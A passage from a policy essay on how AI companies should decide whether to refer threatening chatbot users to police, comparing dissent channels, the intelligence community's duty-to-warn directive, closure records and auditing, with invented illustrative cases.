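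A company can limit inconsistency by giving the right to refer cases to a small trained group instead of everyone who reads flags. Each referrer could judge the same set of old cases, with the outcomes removed, before starting and every few months afterward. If one would refer 15 of 20 cases and another would refer three, their manager can find out why before the difference affects users. The company can run this exercise without waiting for an attack, though it doesn't show which referrer is right.

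Lawyers should advise on each proposed referral the same day but should not be able to veto it. OpenAI made 200 referrals in a quarter, or slightly more than two a day. If each needed an hour of legal advice, they would take less than half of one full-time lawyer's hours. Even if investigators proposed three times as many cases as the company referred, little more than one lawyer would be needed, although covering nights and weekends would require a rota.

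Denying lawyers a veto creates a problem when a disclosure might be illegal. A non-emergency report could be, for example, if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. A lawyer who thinks a referral is unlawful should be able to send it to the independent officer for a same-day decision. The lawyer would have to name the legal problem, so that the officer can tell a legal prohibition from a general worry about liability or bad press. In an emergency, the referrer should be able to call the police before the officer decides.

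Reviewing referrals afterwards can catch patterns that no single case reveals, such as a referrer who reports mentally ill users far more often than other users who pose a similar danger. Reviewers should also read cases that were closed without a referral. If reviewers examine only referrals, investigators will learn that only false alarms get them into trouble, as the Homeland Security collectors did after Portland, and will start closing cases they have the authority to refer.

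Even then, an investigator's authority inside a company is weaker than a California teacher's, because the company can withdraw it. The Next Web (2026) notes that OpenAI's reforms since the shooting are voluntary and that the company can reverse them at any time. An executive who dislikes a referral may be unable to stop it, but can still reassign the investigator or restore the approval requirement before the next one.

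## Channels for staff who disagree

An investigator who has no authority to refer a case can still object when someone else closes it. A dissent channel is a formal way to take that objection to someone other than the person who made the decision. The objector can't change the decision, so the channel helps only if someone who can change it answers in time.

### Writing to the Secretary of State

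American diplomats won the right to submit formal dissents in 1971, when many younger officers opposed the Vietnam War. *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the State Department's rulebook, lets employees who are American citizens write to the Secretary of State about a policy if ordinary channels have not worked. Nobody has to clear the message, and an ambassador who disagrees with it must still send it on promptly. The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary, immediately passes copies to the secretary and a few other senior officials. Its director has two working days to acknowledge the message and normally 30 to 60 working days to reply in substance.

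Diplomats rarely use the State Department's channel for dissent. In *The State Department Dissent Channel*, Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files and an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. They argue that the messages have often influenced policy reviews or the timing of a decision, even when the policy survived. Holzer used to oversee the channel, and outsiders can't easily check this claim because the recent messages are still classified.

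According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), the messages that have become public suggest that dissents "may rarely impact foreign policy". Diplomats objected to American policy on East Pakistan in 1971, Iraq in 2003 and 2004, Syria in 2016 and the travel ban in 2017, apparently without changing it. The exception is a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some people credit with prompting the Dayton peace accords three years later. But public messages are a poor sample, because people tend to leak dissents about famous disputes, in which a president has already taken a side and is unlikely to back down.

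The channel's protections also depend on the leaders it is meant to reach. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that ten officers won an award for a dissent cable opposing the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. It also quotes a comment that the secretary of state had publicly denied the cable's existence.

An AI company could usefully copy the rule on immediate delivery, so that a worried investigator's objection reaches a senior person within minutes. The deadline for a reply suits foreign policy better, because a disputed policy will usually still be in force two months later. A user who has threatened someone may have acted by then.

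### Objecting to a nuclear safety decision

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has one procedure for objecting to a draft and another for objecting to a position it has already taken.

NRC (2020) is a management directive that sets out non-concurrence, the procedure for disagreeing with a draft. An employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document first tries to settle the disagreement informally. If that fails, the employee fills in a form with the objection, its likely effect on the agency's work and an alternative. The employee's supervisor adds comments. A coordinator then agrees a summary of the dispute with the employee and writes an evaluation, which an executive senior to the person signing the document must approve. Everyone who must agree to the document sees the completed form and can withdraw their agreement.

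The signer normally has to wait until all this is finished. The NRC keeps the form as an official record, even if the employee later accepts the majority view.

Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. Under the rules in NRC (2023), the objection goes to a panel of NRC experts who are independent of the dispute, and the employee can suggest members. A senior manager reads the panel's report, makes a decision and explains it. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. If an objection seems to involve an immediate danger to the public, the official who runs the programme must alert managers who can act on it.

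Both procedures have been slow. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about them from staff, managers and outsiders. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to check the others, such as doubts about reviewers' independence. Harrison also recommended appointing an ombudsman to help settle disputes informally, as NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and Pfizer had already done.

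Delay can make an objection pointless. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona that lost one of its two emergency generators in an explosion. Its licence let it run for ten days with only one. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the NRC agreed, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the approval. The 2023 directive set a goal of 135 business days, or about six months, for deciding such an opinion, so a review at that pace would end long after the 62 days were over.

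The agency has since set much shorter targets. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), a non-concurrence used to take 59 business days. The NRC now aims for 11 to 15, and for 11 to 21 for a differing professional opinion. Staff assigned to a dispute work on nothing else, and a screening tool ranks each dispute by its importance to safety. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small and the cases may have been simple. Staff start only about ten formal disputes a year, so it will take a while to learn whether quick reviews are also thorough.

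An AI company should be careful about copying the NRC's practice of holding a document while reviewers consider an objection. Delay favours safety at the NRC because a reactor waiting for a new permission usually stays under the old, stricter rules. But while an AI company delays a decision about a dangerous user, nobody warns the police, which protects the user's privacy but does nothing for the intended victim. The company needs either a quick answer to the objection or a rule that lets the referral to the police go ahead if nobody answers.

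The NRC's practice of showing the objection to everyone who had agreed is more useful. Some of the OpenAI employees who reportedly debated Van Rootselaar's account may have gone along with a closure without hearing the best argument against it.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

An organisation can also appoint people to disagree, as Israel did with the devil's advocate unit in its military intelligence service. The unit's Aramaic name, *ipcha mistabra*, means roughly "the opposite is likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its experienced officers criticise the analysts' papers and write their own about dangers the analysts think unlikely. Their memos go straight to the head of military intelligence and the country's main decision-makers. Ordinary analysts can also write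 "different opinion" memos.

Israeli news outlets have reported that the unit's head warned of a possible confrontation with Hamas in the weeks before October 2023. The army has not published the written warnings, so it is unclear whether they described anything like the invasion that followed. If the reports are right, the unit did its job but did not persuade its readers.

Readers may discount a critic whose job is to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) by comparing groups in which someone sincerely disagreed with the majority to groups in which someone was assigned to disagree. Some groups with an assigned devil's advocate did not know what she really thought, some knew she was arguing against her own opinion, and some knew she believed what she was saying.

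In an experiment by Nemeth's team, a sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates. Adam Grant, an organisational psychologist, puts the increase in solutions at 48% in his book *Originals* (2016). Even an advocate who believed her own argument did worse once the group knew she had been given the role. In a companion experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

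Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported a later test in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups began in agreement and others began divided, and some of each used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how strongly each group favoured information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt's team gave 135 groups a hiring problem they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups that began in agreement on a wrong candidate hardly ever solved it. Groups that began divided did better, even when nobody had started with the right answer.

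In 1990, the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's unchallenged recommendation. All the experiments used artificial problems with no lives at stake, so they are only a rough guide to how a manager would treat an objection about a violent user.

These findings suggest that a company should look for sincere dissenters among its staff before assigning someone to play devil's advocate. An objection from a colleague who usually accepts closures tells the decision-maker more than one from an employee who argues for a referral in every case, which will soon sound like a formality. The 2006 experiment also gives a reason to hear an investigator out even if the recommendation turns out to be wrong, because the argument may bring out a fact nobody had mentioned.

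### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI issued a new dissent policy on 12 January 2026, seven months after it closed the Tumbler Ridge case and four weeks before the attack. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats reports of misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" differently.

Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator, gathers documents and interviews the people involved. It updates the person who made the report within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

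If an investigator thinks a colleague wrongly closed a case, the objection usually fits better under safety concerns than misconduct, since an honest mistake breaks no rule. Safety concerns include any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products could harm "our customers, third parties or society", and OpenAI lists "misuse potential" as an example. But its longer list of examples is about models, features and safeguards, so an investigator might reasonably wonder whether the channel is meant for a dispute about one user.

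OpenAI staff can take a safety concern to the Compliance team at any time, or submit it anonymously. Compliance consults experts and tries to determine "whether the right decision makers are making or have made" the decision in question with enough information. It can then let the decision stand or take it to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for it.

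This test would help an investigator whose evidence never reached the decision-maker. If a manager had closed a case after reading a two-line summary, Compliance could find that the manager knew too little and send the full conversation. The test would help much less if the manager had read everything and dismissed it, because Compliance could conclude that the right person had enough information and stop without asking whether the decision was wrong.

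The policy also asks employees who dislike an outcome to consider whether the decision was "informed by meaningful debate", and adds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for most workplace disputes, but any decision debated by a dozen people would easily pass the test.

An investigator can't count on Compliance to deal with an urgent case in an hour, though nothing in the policy prevents it. The policy has no emergency route for safety concerns, and a team that normally handles fraud and harassment complaints might have nobody on duty at night who can judge a threat.

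OpenAI's channels for staff who disagreed were even weaker before 2026. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) sent concerns about a business or policy decision to the teams responsible for the subject. If that version still applied in June 2025, and OpenAI treated the closure as such a decision, an objector would have been sent back to the people who had just made it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also criticised OpenAI for running its channels through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint became a lawsuit. Compliance now runs the process, but the 2026 policy does not identify the executive Compliance reports to.

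### Going to the police without permission

In its 2026 policy, OpenAI tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without notifying the company first, and it defines outside authorities to include law enforcement agencies. Read literally, this might let an investigator who lost an internal argument contact the police the next day.

An investigator would be unwise to rely on that reading. The agencies OpenAI names, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, mostly enforce rules against companies, so the clause seems meant for complaints about OpenAI, not about its users. The same policy lists mishandling user data and disclosing confidential information without authorisation as misconduct. An employee who gave a user's chats to the police could claim the freedom to report, and OpenAI could still treat the disclosure as misconduct. OpenAI could remove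 the doubt by stating in the policy whether the freedom to report covers threats made by users.

A company would have good reasons to forbid employees who read flagged chats from going to the police on their own. If every one of them could, the most easily alarmed reader would in effect set the company's threshold for reporting. But a company that forbids this has a stronger obligation to give staff a fast way to escalate their concerns internally.

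### Channels at other AI companies

Anthropic has a channel that sounds closer to what an urgent case needs. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alerting and response system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services. The company also has a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs the risks of its most capable models. The emergency system could help an employee raise an alarm about a user, but it is less clear whether it would help an employee contest a decision its responders had already made.

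In December 2025 Anthropic published its rules for the anonymous channel, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. AIWI found at the time that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral had published only fragments of their policies, or nothing.

Outside ratings are of some use in judging these policies, but of little use for urgent cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, on measures where the best policies scored 10. Meta got 2.2, xAI 1.0 and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy accessible and 3 for the range of people it protected, while Anthropic scored 0 and 10 on those measures. The institute's *Indicator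 Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) shows that Anthropic had no public policy at that point, which explains its zero. Both assessments date from November 2025, before the newer OpenAI and Anthropic documents.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a "catastrophic risk" or a violation of the Act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

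The law would probably not help an investigator who objected to a decision like the one in June 2025. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which it defines narrowly. Someone who reviews individual violent users may not qualify, and a contractor does not. The definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle. It requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the Tumbler Ridge attack did not reach that scale.

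Even a larger shooting that someone planned and told a chatbot about would normally fall outside the definition. The model itself must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Legislators were thinking of dangers from the models themselves. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of trouble with its own AI agents.

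An older California law protects employees more broadly when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. But a company that decides not to refer a dangerous user breaks no law unless a law requires the referral. An employee might argue that the user's threat was itself a crime, but testing that argument in court would be a considerable risk.

No general federal law protects private employees who report a danger to the public. Congress has protected whistleblowers subject by subject, in areas such as securities fraud and nuclear safety. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect AI workers who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. That wording comes much closer to covering a case like Tumbler Ridge than SB 53 does, though courts would still have to decide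 whether the danger came from the AI or only from its user.

European employees who object to a closure may be better protected than colleagues in San Francisco. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of EU law in many fields, and requires employers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled, but OpenAI's policy has a European appendix that protects good-faith reports of possible breaches even when the law is uncertain.

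OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. The chapter covers internal governance and incident reporting for advanced models. Like SB 53, it mainly covers what a model might do, and gives an investigator little help in a dispute about a person.

### A second review on the same day

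The invented warehouse case shows how little time an objector may have. The user wrote that his former supervisor, Dale, would be alone at 6 a.m. on Friday. Suppose a manager closes the case at 2 p.m. on Thursday because the user is writing a thriller. The investigator knows that nobody called Dale appears in the drafts, and has 16 hours to object before Dale is alone.

| Channel | Time allowed |
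|---|---|
| State Department dissent | Acknowledgement in 2 working days, reply normally in 30 to 60 |
| NRC non-concurrence | 11 to 15 business days |
| NRC differing professional opinion | 11 to 21 business days |
| OpenAI misconduct report | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days |
| OpenAI safety concern | No deadline |
| Anonymous report under SB 53 | Monthly updates |
| Internal report under the EU directive | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback within 3 months |

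None of these channels guarantees even an acknowledgement before Friday morning. They were built for disputes about policies and misconduct, which is reasonable, but it means that a company needs something separate for individual threats. A same-day second review could work like this:

1. Anyone who has read the conversation can object to a closure, without a manager's permission. The objection needs only the disputed point and the time by which it matters.
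2. The case goes to an on-call reader who took no part in the first decision and does not report to the person who made it.
3. The reader goes through the conversation and writes down a view before seeing the manager's reasons or the investigator's argument.
4. The reader then reads both and decides, within two hours if the threat could be carried out that day or the next, and otherwise by the end of the day.
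5. The reader sends the investigator and the manager a short explanation that answers the disputed point.

In the warehouse case, the investigator could object at 2:15 and have an answer by 4:30, which would leave the police the evening to find Dale.

The rule on reporting lines may be hard to follow at OpenAI because Kwon oversees both the investigators and the lawyers. If he or someone under him closed a case, the second reader would have to come from another part of the company or from outside it.

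The reader must also have the authority to refer the case. Compliance can raise a concern with senior leaders under OpenAI's policy, but a reader who could only make a recommendation would spend the afternoon on the case without changing the decision.

Such a review doesn't have to take much time. At the invented company with 50,000 flagged accounts, the third review closes cases involving about 2.2 real threats and 40 harmless users. Suppose staff object to half of the closures that involve a real threat and a tenth of the others. The on-call reader then gets about five cases. If that reader refers 70% of the real threats and 10% of the harmless users, the company catches about 0.8 more attackers and raises 0.4 more false alarms.

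That is far better than the 18 false alarms for each additional attacker that the company would accept by dropping its third review. The objections help by directing the second reader to a small group of cases where real threats are more common. The figures are probably too favourable, because these cases have already misled one careful reader and may mislead another. If the second reader referred only 40% of the real threats and 30% of the harmless users, the company would raise nearly three false alarms for each additional attacker, still far fewer than 18.

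The scheme would lose this advantage if staff objected to everything, or if they stopped objecting because their managers resented it. Managers should not count a good-faith objection against an employee, even when the second reader rejects it. But the employee should get only one such review unless new evidence appears. Otherwise an investigator could keep asking for new readers until one agreed, which could lead to the police visiting a harmless user.

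## What to write down and when to look again

A second reader of a disputed case, or anyone who reopens a case months later, needs to know what the first decision-maker read and why that person closed it. American intelligence agencies have had a rule about recording such decisions since 2015, and it is the closest existing model for an AI company.

### The intelligence agencies' duty to warn

James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, signed Intelligence Community Directive 191 in July 2015. The directive (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Duty to Warn*) requires an agency that acquires "credible and specific" information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping to warn the intended victim or the people responsible for protecting them. The victim can be a foreigner, and the target can be a building or a business. The principle was already several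 decades old in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015).

An employee who finds such information must report it to their agency immediately. A senior officer then checks that it is credible and specific enough for a useful warning. The agency can waive the duty, but a different senior officer should make that decision. The directive lists six acceptable grounds, and agencies can add their own:

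- The victim, or whoever protects the victim, already knows about the threat.
- The victim is at risk only because of taking part in an insurgency or other armed conflict.
- The agency has reasonable grounds to think that the victim takes part in or directly supports terrorism, or is involved in assassination, drug trafficking or violent crime.
- A warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations.
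- A warning would do the same to a foreign government that supplied the information.
- There is no reasonable way to warn the victim.

If officials are unsure whether a threat meets the threshold and no ground for a waiver applies, they should warn. When a threat leaves no time for consultation, they can warn first and notify the other agencies within five days. Agencies must keep records of the warnings they give, the senior officers' reviews, and their reasons for not warning someone.

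A company could copy most of this, but the directive has a gap that would matter more in a trust and safety team. Its recording rules apply only once somebody thinks a threat may meet the threshold. If an employee decides alone that a threat is not credible, nobody has to report or record it. Trust and safety reviewers close nearly all their cases this way, and OpenAI says the June 2025 case also fell short of its threshold. A company therefore needs to record the cases that fell short of the threshold as well as those that met it but went no further.

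The rule to warn when in doubt also transfers badly to AI companies. Warning an intended victim seldom harms an innocent person, but reporting a user may send armed officers to an innocent person's home. Reviewers are also unsure about much of what they read, so a company that referred every doubtful case would refer far too many people.

The written list of grounds is more useful. A company might allow a manager to hold back a case that meets the threshold only if the police already have the information, the law forbids disclosure, or nobody can identify or locate the user. A manager who wanted to avoid embarrassment would then have to write down a false reason, which is riskier than giving no reason.

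### What is known of compliance

Outsiders know little about how well agencies follow the directive. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had intercepted Saudi officials discussing a plan to capture him. The State Department said the government had no advance knowledge. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists sought records that would show whether the agencies had considered warning him. The intelligence agencies refused to confirm or deny that they had such records, and a federal appeals court accepted that answer in 2021.

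The government is more forthcoming when it has given a warning. Officials said they had warned Iran before bombers struck the city of Kerman in January 2024, and Russia before gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall that March. These few announced warnings show that the government uses the policy even for adversaries, but not how often agencies stayed silent.

Critics have also objected to the grounds for a waiver. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015), a post on a national security blog, pointed to the exceptions for drug dealers and insurgents, and recalled that the FBI had not alerted members of the Occupy Wall Street protest movement to a threat against them. That happened before Clapper signed the directive, so the FBI was not in breach of it. The Knight Institute's *DOS Wiki*, a State Department wiki entry that is among the policy documents now public, explains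 whom agencies must warn and notes that they can waive the duty, but it doesn't show how officials apply the rule.

The directive creates no right that a victim's family could enforce in court. Records kept under it may help the agencies learn from their decisions, but they have not settled the public dispute over Khashoggi because nobody outside the government can read them. A company that keeps careful records but shows them to no one will have the same problem.

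### A closure record, filled in

A closure record is a written account of who at the company decided to close a case without a referral, and why. The decision-maker completes it at the end, whereas the note sent with an escalated case is written before the decision. In the invented example below, a man has been writing to a chatbot about the landlady who evicted him.

| Entry | Invented example |
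|---|---|
| Times | Flagged Monday 2 March, 09:40. Closed Tuesday 3 March, 16:10. |
| Evidence read | Weiss and Adair read all 61 messages since 20 February. Calder read the 14 flagged messages and the chatbot's replies to them. Nobody read older conversations. |
| Threshold applied | Version 3, which requires two of target, means and time. Target: the landlady. Means: none. Time: none. Not met. |
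| Recommendations, written separately | Weiss: non-emergency report to the police, 2% chance of an attack. Adair: close, 0.3%. |
| Decider | Ruth Calder, head of investigations. Banned the account, no referral. |
| Reasons | "He is furious about the eviction, but he is taking it to a tribunal and asked for help making his complaint politer. I think 'she'll find out what losing everything is like' is about the money he wants from her." |
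| Dissent, in the dissenter's words | Weiss: "The tribunal explains the anger. It doesn't explain why he has mentioned twice that she lives alone." |
| Reopen | On 15 April, the day after the tribunal hearing. Earlier if there is a new flag, a new account or a change to version 3. |

Calder applied version 3 correctly, and her reading of the man's worst sentence is plausible. But she did not answer Weiss. She had read only 14 of the 61 messages, so she may not have seen the remarks about the landlady living alone. A second reader could spot the missing reply in a minute, and the company could prevent the omission by requiring the decider to respond to any dissent before closing the case.

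If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and referrals work one time in ten, Weiss's estimate is high enough to justify a report but Adair's is not. If Weiss is right, version 3 is preventing a worthwhile referral, and someone should tell whoever writes the thresholds.

The record should name one person as the decision-maker, even if a dozen people discussed the case. O'Leary did not say in the letter who had decided against a referral, and Bond reported that the plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about it. A record from June 2025 listing that person's name, the time of the decision and the investigators' recommendation could have settled most of that dispute.

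It could do so only if people trusted that nobody had rewritten it. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a Korean lawyer's commentary on the case, argues that companies should keep the basis for each decision and the chain of approval in a form that nobody can change afterwards. Staff who find a mistake can add a dated correction below the original entry.

### When to reopen a case

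When a banned user opens a new account, the company should reopen the case and reread it. It should not make an automatic referral, because most people who come back after a ban probably just want to use the product again. This only works if the company notices the return. OpenAI's detection system did not connect Van Rootselaar's second account with her first, so even an excellent closure record would not have led anyone to reopen the case.

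A new flag should reopen the case too, and the software should show the old record to whoever reviews the flag. If the man in the example wrote from another account in April that he had lost at the tribunal, a reviewer without the record would see only an unhappy litigant and wouldn't know that Weiss had raised a point nobody answered.

A fixed review date helps only if the record also states what to check. The company receives no more messages from an account after banning it, so a reviewer who opens the file on 15 April may find nothing new since March. In this case, the reviewer would need to check whether the man had opened another account after the hearing.

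Changing the escalation threshold affects many cases at once. Suppose the invented company with 50,000 flagged accounts has required a target, a means and a time, and now decides that any two are enough. About 670 of its closed cases would meet the new test, including three or four that belong to future attackers. If reviewers had ticked which details they saw in each case, staff could search for all 670 and reread them in about 225 hours, at 20 minutes each. Without those ticks, they would have to reread almost 50,000 accounts, which would take more than 16,000 hours.

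### The flags Canada asked OpenAI to re-examine

OpenAI faced this problem in early 2026. O'Leary had written that under the revised criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025, which raised the question of how many other closed accounts would also meet them.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, spoke to Sam Altman on 4 March and asked OpenAI to reassess whether each message it had flagged in the past year should be referred to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Solomon said Altman had agreed. In a statement quoted in paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), Solomon promised that the review would determine whether the company had missed other cases and "ensure they are promptly reported to the RCMP".

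The evidence that OpenAI agreed to the review, and had begun it, is Solomon's account of what Altman told him. Solomon told reporters that Altman had said reassessments were already under way, but OpenAI would not comment on the request, Osman reported. In BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the conversation and described changes to the referral criteria, but did not specifically confirm that the company would apply them to old cases.

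The company's later publications do not report a result. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has figures for January to June 2026, when a review under way in March would have produced its first findings. They include 28 emergency government requests for data and 126,597 child-safety reports, but no count of the company's own referrals to the police. In February, O'Leary had promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". The October announcement of more than 200 referrals had no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so readers can't tell whether any of them came from old flags.

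OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may not help either, because it will cover the second half of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, and OpenAI could have finished re-examining the old flags before July. The company could easily fill the gap by publishing how many closed cases it reread, how many it then referred, and how old those cases were. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) says British Columbia's lawsuit shows that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, but this is an allegation and may not concern the old flags.

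Solomon said in Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* that by 10 April the Canadian AI Safety Institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report. The institute would also have to read closed cases to check whether staff apply the protocols as written.

### What an auditor could measure

An auditor could start by measuring the time from the first flag to the final decision. The average would hide the cases that matter, so the company should also report the slowest tenth of cases and the stage at which each one waited. Measurement should start when the software raises the flag rather than when a person opens the case, so that it includes any time the flag sat unread.

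The share of recommendations that managers overrule is harder to interpret. A rate of zero may mean that investigators and managers agree, or that investigators have stopped recommending referrals they expect managers to reject. A rate of 60% may mean that a manager is dismissive or that investigators are overeager. The auditor should therefore read the overruled cases and check whether the manager's reasons address the recommendation.

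A random sample of closed cases will hardly ever contain a real threat, so an auditor who rereads one without knowing how the users later behaved is unlikely to find a miss. The invented company closes about 49,987 cases, and 6.6 of them belong to future attackers. A random sample of 500 has about a 6% chance of including at least one of these. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 18,000 cases.

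A clean sample is therefore weak reassurance. If an auditor reads 500 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6% (three divided by the sample size). At this company, that rate would mean about 300 missed attackers. There were only ten in total, so the clean sample can't rule out that all of them were missed.

The auditor can do much better by reading more of the cases that earlier reviewers found worrying:

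| Where the case closed (invented figures) | Closed cases | Attackers among them | Cases the auditor reads | Attackers expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 48,992 | 2 | 300 | 0.01 |
| Second review | 952 | 2.4 | 300 | 0.8 |
| Third review | 42 | 2.2 | 42 | 2.2 |

This auditor reads 642 cases and can expect about three to involve attackers. A random sample of that size would contain fewer than 0.1 attackers on average. The auditor still has to recognise the attackers, and the two attackers whom the first review dismissed will almost certainly go undetected.

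Mistakes in applying the threshold are easier to find because they can be common. If reviewers misapply the test in 5% of closures, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. At Homeland Security, inspectors found no sign that collectors had considered two of the criteria, and ten closed cases would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

A company can also plant test cases. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose machines sometimes insert the image of a weapon into an ordinary X-ray. If reviewers escalated 35 of 50 invented threats, the auditor could estimate that they catch between 55% and 82% of similar threats. A serious limitation is that the people who invent the cases may share the reviewers' mistaken ideas about what an attacker writes, so the estimate may not apply to real threats.

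Companies are unlikely to publish unflattering results voluntarily. Osman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* that Premier Eby complained companies face "no apparent consequences" for missing their own thresholds. An outside auditor could at least choose the sample, so the company could not pick its most flattering cases.

### Lawsuits and candour

A company's lawyers will probably object that closure records would help anyone who sues. OpenAI faces dozens of suits, a privacy investigation whose demand for documents it is challenging in court, and a coroner's inquest that will consider the role of AI. Judge Corley's refusal to seal most of the chat records shows that a company can't count on keeping sensitive material private. An investigator who imagines a hostile lawyer reading her dissent aloud may soften it or leave it out.

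This is a real drawback, but a company without closure records still has emails and chat messages, and plaintiffs can demand those. People write such messages quickly and for one another, so the messages may make a careful decision look careless. Closure records also protect staff who decided reasonably. If Calder's reasoning was sound, she is better off with her own account from the time than with a colleague's memory two years later.

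The commentary by 정 raises a harder version of the problem, that a company that looks for dangerous users may end up with more liability than one that never looks. Detailed records could add to that unfairness. American law has addressed similar problems in other fields. It keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, and a 2005 law protects certain analyses of medical errors while leaving the patient's ordinary medical record available to the courts. A law for AI companies could likewise protect later audits but leave the original closure record open to plaintiffs, so that a family could still find out who made the decision and why.

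Lawyers may also try to shield the records by taking part in every closure and calling the result legal advice. American courts protect confidential requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into a business decision does not automatically make it privileged. At OpenAI, legal advice could be hard to separate from business decisions, since Kwon says the legal department helps apply the referral standards. The company could keep legal advice in a separate file and limit the closure record to the facts, the recommendations, the decider's reasons and a note that the decider consulted a lawyer.

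### Innocent users and empty forms

Nearly everyone in these files is harmless. A closure record may contain a person's worst thoughts next to a stranger's estimate of whether he will kill someone, and a leak could ruin his life. Police or a litigant could also ask a court for the record. These risks are the strongest objection to keeping records and a good reason to record much less about most cases.

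At the first review, a few ticked boxes and a reason code are enough. The second review might add a quotation and a probability. Only the third needs a full record, so the hypothetical company would keep one for 42 of 50,000 people. Only the reviewers on a reopened case, the independent officer and the auditor should have access to the files. Staff who train models or sell advertising have no reason to see them. The company should log every time someone opens a file.

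The records should also expire. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after OpenAI banned her, and Solomon asked for a year of flags, so one year is a sensible minimum for the short records. Google's 55-day limit for developers' prompts would have erased a June conversation by August. Full records might last two or three years, because a banned user can return long after the ban. These periods are judgements, and someone who gives more weight to privacy could defend shorter ones. The company should set the schedule in advance and suspend it when a lawsuit requires the evidence. If it deletes a file soon after an attack, it will look as if it is hiding something, even if the deletion was routine.

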